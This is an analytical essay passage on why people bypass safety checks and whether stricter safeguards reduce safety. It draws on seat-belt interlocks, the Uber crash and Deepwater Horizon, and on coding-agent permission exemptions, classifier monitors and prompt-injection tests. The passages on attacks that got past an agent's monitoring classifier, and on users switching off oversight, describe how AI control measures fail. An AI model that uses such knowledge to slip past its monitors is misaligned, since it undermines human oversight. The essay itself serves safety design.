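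The argument fails when the situation gets worse while the agent is idle. An agent that investigates a break-in, as at Hugging Face, is useful because it is fast, and the intruder can keep moving while the agent is stopped. The harm from a stop is roughly the harm per hour multiplied by the number of hours until somebody takes over. If a monitor halts an agent that is repairing a hospital's prescription system at 2 a.m. and nobody notices until 7, the delay is five hours. If someone on call responds in ten minutes, the delay is a thirtieth as long. The same false alarm can therefore be trivial at one hospital and dangerous at another, even if both use the same AI.

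Developers can reduce the harm by dividing a task so that it is safe to stop at any point. Databases have long done this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. The agent replacing the stolen passwords could install and test each new password before disabling the old one, so that a halt would leave every service running. But the forty accounts that the agent hadn't reached would remain exposed for as long as it was stopped.

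Letting the agent finish before it stops would give a misbehaving agent more time with the same access, so it is safer to leave the final steps to ordinary software that people wrote and tested in advance. In the password example, a short program could lock the remaining forty accounts as soon as the agent halts. This keeps the intruder out but also cuts off the employees and services that use those accounts. The company has to decide beforehand whether it would rather have the intruder or the outage for a few hours.

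## Why people switch safeguards off, and whether stricter ones make systems less safe

The people a safeguard interrupts can often *bypass* it, which here means switching it off, exempting actions from it, or moving to a system without it. Someone who approves every warning without reading it leaves the safeguard on but gets about as little protection as if it were off.

| What people do | Example | What the operator sees |
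|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | A driver unplugs the sensor for a seat-belt warning | The safeguard is off, if anyone checks |
| Write a broad exemption | A programmer lets an AI agent run any Python code without asking | The safeguard is on and raises few alarms |
| Ignore it | A user approves every request at once | Quick approvals of nearly everything |
| Move elsewhere | A security team runs an open-weight model instead | One user fewer |

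A safeguard can look better than it is when the users it blocks most often leave. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests from 900 users who do ordinary work and 30% of requests from 100 users who do borderline work. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the filter wrongly blocks 3.1% of them overall. After 80 of the 100 borderline users leave, that rate falls to 0.75%. A developer who watched only this rate would think the filter had improved, although it hasn't changed.

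### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

American cars of the early 1970s had a warning light and buzzer for unfastened seat belts. Drivers could disable both permanently by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. In August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring an *interlock* on new cars, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had sat down and then fastened their belts.

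The interlock worked well at first. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, report that about 67% of people in the front seats of 1974 cars wore belts that year, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. But belt use in the 1974 cars fell from 76% in February 1974 to 43% in June 1975, as many owners disconnected the interlock or learned to bypass it.

Late in 1974, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Manufacturers changed their cars in stages, so 1975 models came with several systems. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 3,153 owners and drivers of these cars.

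| System in the car when new | Disconnected | Fooled by the driver | Drivers who usually wore a belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 36% | 12% | 50% |
| Light and buzzer that continued until the driver buckled up | 20% | 16% | 70% |
| Light and buzzer that stopped after 4 to 8 seconds | 4% | 4% | 33% |
| None | – | – | 24% |

The interlock, the strictest system, had the most bypasses, while the gentler continuous buzzer had the highest belt use. Almost nobody disconnected the gentlest system, but belt use with it was little higher than with no system. Buyers got whichever version the factory was installing when it built their car, so the comparison wasn't an experiment, and only 326 drivers had the continuous buzzer. But roadside observers found a similar gap among drivers they could match to interviews, with belts on 65% of those with the continuous buzzer and 50% of those with the interlock.

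False alarms were at most a minor cause of the bypasses. About 11% of owners with an interlock or continuous buzzer reported a malfunction, so even if all of the interlock owners among them had disconnected it, faults would explain less than a third of the disconnections. Even a working interlock made drivers buckle up needlessly to let the engine idle or to move the car a few metres. Mostly, however, the interlock correctly detected that the driver had no belt on, and many people resented being forced to wear one. Some wrote to Congress to complain. According to Marist Poll, NHTSA attributed the opposition partly to low belt use, which was then 11 to 14%.

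NHTSA had some warning of this. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes an earlier trial in rental cars, where belt use was 56% with an interlock and about 50% with a buzzer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car. NHTSA went ahead without a larger trial, and The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* says manufacturers had only about six months to prepare.

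Repeal removed the seat-belt interlock requirement for everyone, including buyers who would have kept the interlock, and a short reminder replaced it. In a later test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore belts in rental cars with the short reminder, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder. The short reminder was still the federal standard in 2004.

### Emergency braking in Uber's test car

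On March 18, 2018, Uber's self-driving test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported investigators' early finding that emergency braking was turned off while the computer was driving, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". In its final report, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described two separate decisions.

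The first was to switch off Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. The reason for the decision was this conflict between the two systems, though misread signals might have caused false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

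The second decision did concern false alarms. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

It is less clear how much that second mattered. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, but it kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could have missed her only by braking harder than Uber allowed, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften a crash.

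A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph within Uber's limits, but to about 14 mph with the car's full braking power. The limits on braking probably mattered more than the pause before braking, and recognizing the pedestrian's path earlier would have mattered more than either.

Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the pause began, and the operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB testified to the Senate that switching off Volvo's warning and braking systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. Uber later changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable.

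### The alarms on Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from a blown-out well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited". Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010) quotes him as saying managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) cites a technician's testimony that it was standard practice to set some gas detectors to show a warning on the control panel without sounding an alarm.

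Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the general alarm's configuration was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. It said the individual fire and gas alarms were in good condition and had not been bypassed. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* argues that inhibiting an alarm stopped only the automatic alert to the whole rig, and that the crew on watch still received the warning. The Coast Guard also found that the general alarm was manual by design. Only one witness's account supports the claim that false alarms were the motive, and the parties dispute how much protection the setting removed.

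It is also doubtful that the setting caused the deaths. The bridge received several gas alarms, and the 11 who died were last seen awake and working on or near the drill floor or in the mud pump room. The engines may have ignited some of the gas. Nobody shut them down because the crew had not been trained on when to do so. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain that the engine-room gas detectors did not shut the engines down automatically because the rig needed them to hold its position over the well.

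A second bypass on the rig fits the pattern of false alarms better. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well, stood in an enclosure with raised air pressure to keep gas out. The panel automatically lost power if the pressure dropped, which could happen just from opening its doors. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the crew kept this cutoff permanently switched off to avoid needless shutdowns. A crew member had told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same. The investigators could not establish what ignited the gas, so they could not tell whether this bypass contributed to the disaster.

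### Exemptions in Claude Code

People who use Anthropic's coding agent can avoid its approval requests in several ways. Anthropic published these figures for 2026:

- By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that exempted some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) from approval.
- 62% of users had either used the mode that skips all requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
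- 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

Some exemptions are sensible, such as one for a single command that runs a project's tests. But Anthropic says that 5% of people allow any shell command and another 43% exempt whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write a program to do anything. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. Almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent a nearly unlimited exemption in the first case, and about 24% of all users did in the second. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

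The 62% includes both people who switched off every request and people who once dismissed a harmless one, so it does not mean that 62% worked without protection. The 25% is a share of sessions rather than people, and some of those sessions may have run on disposable copies where the agent could do little damage. The three groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added.

Needless requests are a likely reason people did this, although none of the figures confirms it. Someone who approves 97% of requests gains little from answering them, and Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto toward bypassing the checks entirely. An experiment that varied the number of requests between users would show how strongly interruptions lead people to bypass the checks, but Anthropic has not published one.

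Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, ignores the broadest exemptions and keeps the narrow ones. If a user had exempted all Python code, that code is checked again without the user having to delete the rule. But Anthropic did not change the setting for people who had already chosen a different default, so making auto mode standard may not affect users who had switched off all the checks.

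### The argument against strictness

*Bypass* is the basis of an argument that a stricter safeguard can make a system less safe. *Trust Levels for Coding Agents*, a blog post from the access-control company Permit.io, describes teams that first require approval for everything, then tire of it and switch the requests off, and end up with almost no oversight. The post offers no data, and the company sells an alternative, but the reasoning can be set out in three premises:

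1. In dense conditions, a stricter safeguard blocks more legitimate work.
2. People whose legitimate work it blocks bypass it.
3. A bypass removes all of its protection.

If these are true, a looser safeguard can leave less harm than a strict one. Let *m* be the miss rate and *b* the share of users who bypass the safeguard. If all users produce harmful actions at the same rate, the share of harmful actions that the safeguard stops is

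(1 − *b*)(1 − *m*).

Suppose a strict safeguard misses 5% of harmful actions and 40% of users bypass it. It stops 60% × 95% = 57% of harmful actions and lets 43% through. A looser one misses 17%, but only 5% of users bypass it. It stops 95% × 83% = 79% and lets 21% through, about half as many. The strict one would stop more if fewer than 17% of its users bypassed it.

Even if the strict safeguard caught every harmful action it checked, 40% of all harmful actions would still get through, because it doesn't check anything done by users who have switched it off. Yet it would rank first in a laboratory test where nobody can switch it off.

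The looser safeguard also has to work reasonably well. If 5% of users bypassed it and it missed more than 40% of harmful actions, it would do worse than the strict one. The short seat-belt reminder was not effective enough. Hardly anyone disconnected it, but belt use was still lower than with the interlock.

The result also depends on who the users are. Suppose few people who do ordinary work bypass either safeguard, because neither often interrupts them.

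| Users and safeguard | Share who bypass it | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, strict | 3% | 92% |
| Ordinary work, looser | 2% | 81% |
| Borderline work, strict | 40% | 57% |
| Borderline work, looser | 5% | 79% |

With these invented numbers, the best policy is to keep the strict safeguard for ordinary users and give the looser one to people whose work is often borderline. A developer who tested only ordinary users would choose the strict one for everybody.

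### Catching more without blocking more

The first premise holds if a developer makes a safeguard stricter by lowering its threshold, but it can fail if the developer improves the suspicion score instead. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed how attacks got past auto mode's classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the files and systems it protects. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught.

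For example, the classifier now checks whether code is being uploaded to a team's private store or to a public site. Anthropic does not say how the changes affected false positives, so some of the improvement may have come from extra caution rather than better judgement.

Better accuracy would not have kept the interlock in use, because drivers disliked it even when it was right. Accuracy is more likely to help with coding agents, because their users mostly want to get on with legitimate work. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so it would be safer even if nobody bypassed either method. Its success is therefore not evidence that looser safeguards are safer.

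### Safeguards that users can't remove

A developer can also try to make a safeguard impossible to bypass. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter every request there, and users cannot turn the filter off. An employer can lock the settings on its staff's machines. If nobody could bypass it, the strict safeguard in the example would let through only 5% of harmful actions.

People may still find a way around a stricter safeguard. NHTSA designed the interlock to defeat the tricks people had used to silence the earlier buzzer, but owners unplugged the sensor under the seat or cut its wires. Of the men Westefeld and Phillips interviewed, 12% said a dealer had disconnected their warning system and 10% said they had done it themselves. Anthropic gives auto mode some rules that it should never waive, such as a ban on sending secrets outside the company, but a user can still leave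 auto mode or run a blocked command by hand.

Obstacles can help even when determined people get past them. A user who has to run one forbidden command by hand sees that command and keeps the protection for everything else. Switching off all checks removes both benefits. The Transportation Research Board notes that drivers were less likely to disable a safety system in a rental car than in their own, so whether people bypass a safeguard also depends on who owns the equipment.

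A user who can't remove a filter can still move to another model, as Hugging Face's investigators did.

### What remains after a bypass

The third premise is often too strong, because other safeguards may remain. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to plant malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with all permission checks switched off. The models' own training stopped nearly all of these attacks, so switching the checks off added little risk in this test.

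The same bypass had a larger effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, raising the attack success rate from 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review to 19.03% with full access. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its review system, so the results are weak evidence about which product is safer now. The comparison also tested only planted instructions, and a model that resists those can still delete the wrong database by mistake.

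In the worked example, the gap between the two systems narrows if other safeguards still stop some of the harmful actions by people who bypass either system. If they stop half of those actions, the strict system stops 77% of harmful actions overall and the looser one stops 81%. The strict system becomes better once the other safeguards stop more than about 62% of the harmful actions by people who bypass.

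A single bypass can remove protection from many people. On the Deepwater Horizon, a few people could change alarm settings that affected all 126 people on board. In such places, whether the people who control a safeguard tolerate it matters more than what share of users would.

### Who bypasses a safeguard

People who bypass a safeguard may be more or less dangerous than those who keep it. An experienced programmer, for example, might switch off approval requests only when working on a copy with nothing valuable in it. If the 40% who bypass the strict safeguard produced only 10% of the harmful actions, 14.5% of all harmful actions would get through. With the looser safeguard, about 18% would get through if the few who bypass it were equally careful, so the strict one would be the better choice.

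Attackers are likely to bypass any safeguard they can. If they would switch off both a stricter safeguard and a looser one, the extra strictness doesn't stop them and slows honest users down, so the choice between the two depends only on which better prevents accidents. A developer who fears deliberate misuse needs a safeguard that attackers can't remove.

In the seat-belt survey, the choice of system mattered more for drivers with neutral views, who could still be persuaded, than for those hostile to belts. Among neutral drivers, 54% wore a belt in cars that came with an interlock, 69% with the continuous buzzer and 15% with the short reminder. Among hostile drivers, the figures were 9%, 13% and 5%. Some of this pattern follows from how Westefeld and Phillips defined the groups, because they based their measure of attitude partly on whether the system had increased a driver's belt use.

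No one has published comparable figures for AI agents. A developer could collect them by measuring how often agents take harmful actions on similar tasks with the safeguard on and off, and by asking people why they switched it off.

### When a single miss could be catastrophic

The worked example treats every harmful action as equally bad, but helping someone make a biological weapon could kill thousands of people. Suppose 20 people a year try to get such help from a hosted model whose filter they can't remove. A strict filter that misses 5% of attempts would let one person succeed on average, while a looser one that misses 17% would let 3.4 succeed.

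Suppose the strict filter also blocks a million more harmless questions a year, and each block takes ten minutes of a researcher's time. That adds up to about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. This is a large loss, and it would be larger if some of the blocked work would have led to a vaccine. But it is small compared with the harm of 2.4 more people a year getting help with weapons that could start an epidemic. The rule that sets the threshold by how much harm each mistake does therefore favours the strict filter by a wide margin.

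High stakes alone do not justify a strict filter, however. If 40% of the people seeking weapons could switch the strict filter off, it would let through more than eight of the 20, about twice as many as the looser one. The worse a miss would be, the more important it is that nobody can remove the filter. Users can't remove Anthropic's biology filters on its own service. Those who are blocked can leave, but they can't get an unfiltered answer from the same model. How much harm the filters prevent then depends on how much less an attacker could learn elsewhere.

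### Where the argument holds

The argument against strict safeguards is most convincing for tools that people control themselves, when needless interruptions are common and a typical mistake is serious but recoverable. Coding agents on developers' own machines fit this description well. The argument is weak for a hosted model's biology filter. Tools whose settings are fixed by an employer fall in between, because employees can't switch the safeguard off but may do the work on a personal account.

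Developers who are unsure often prefer to start strict and loosen later. This is sensible when people can't remove the safeguard, because developers can correct a wrongful block but not a catastrophe. Starting strict is riskier when people can remove the safeguard, because they may not switch it back on once it improves. If 40% of users bypass the strict safeguard in the example and none of them return after the developer loosens it, the looser one will stop only 50% of harmful actions, fewer than the strict one did.

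An exemption that expires would reduce this problem. Permit.io recommends short-lived permissions for emergencies, with a record of who granted them. With such an exemption, the Deepwater Horizon crew could have switched off the control panel's automatic stop for an hour while people went in and out, and it would then have come back on by itself.
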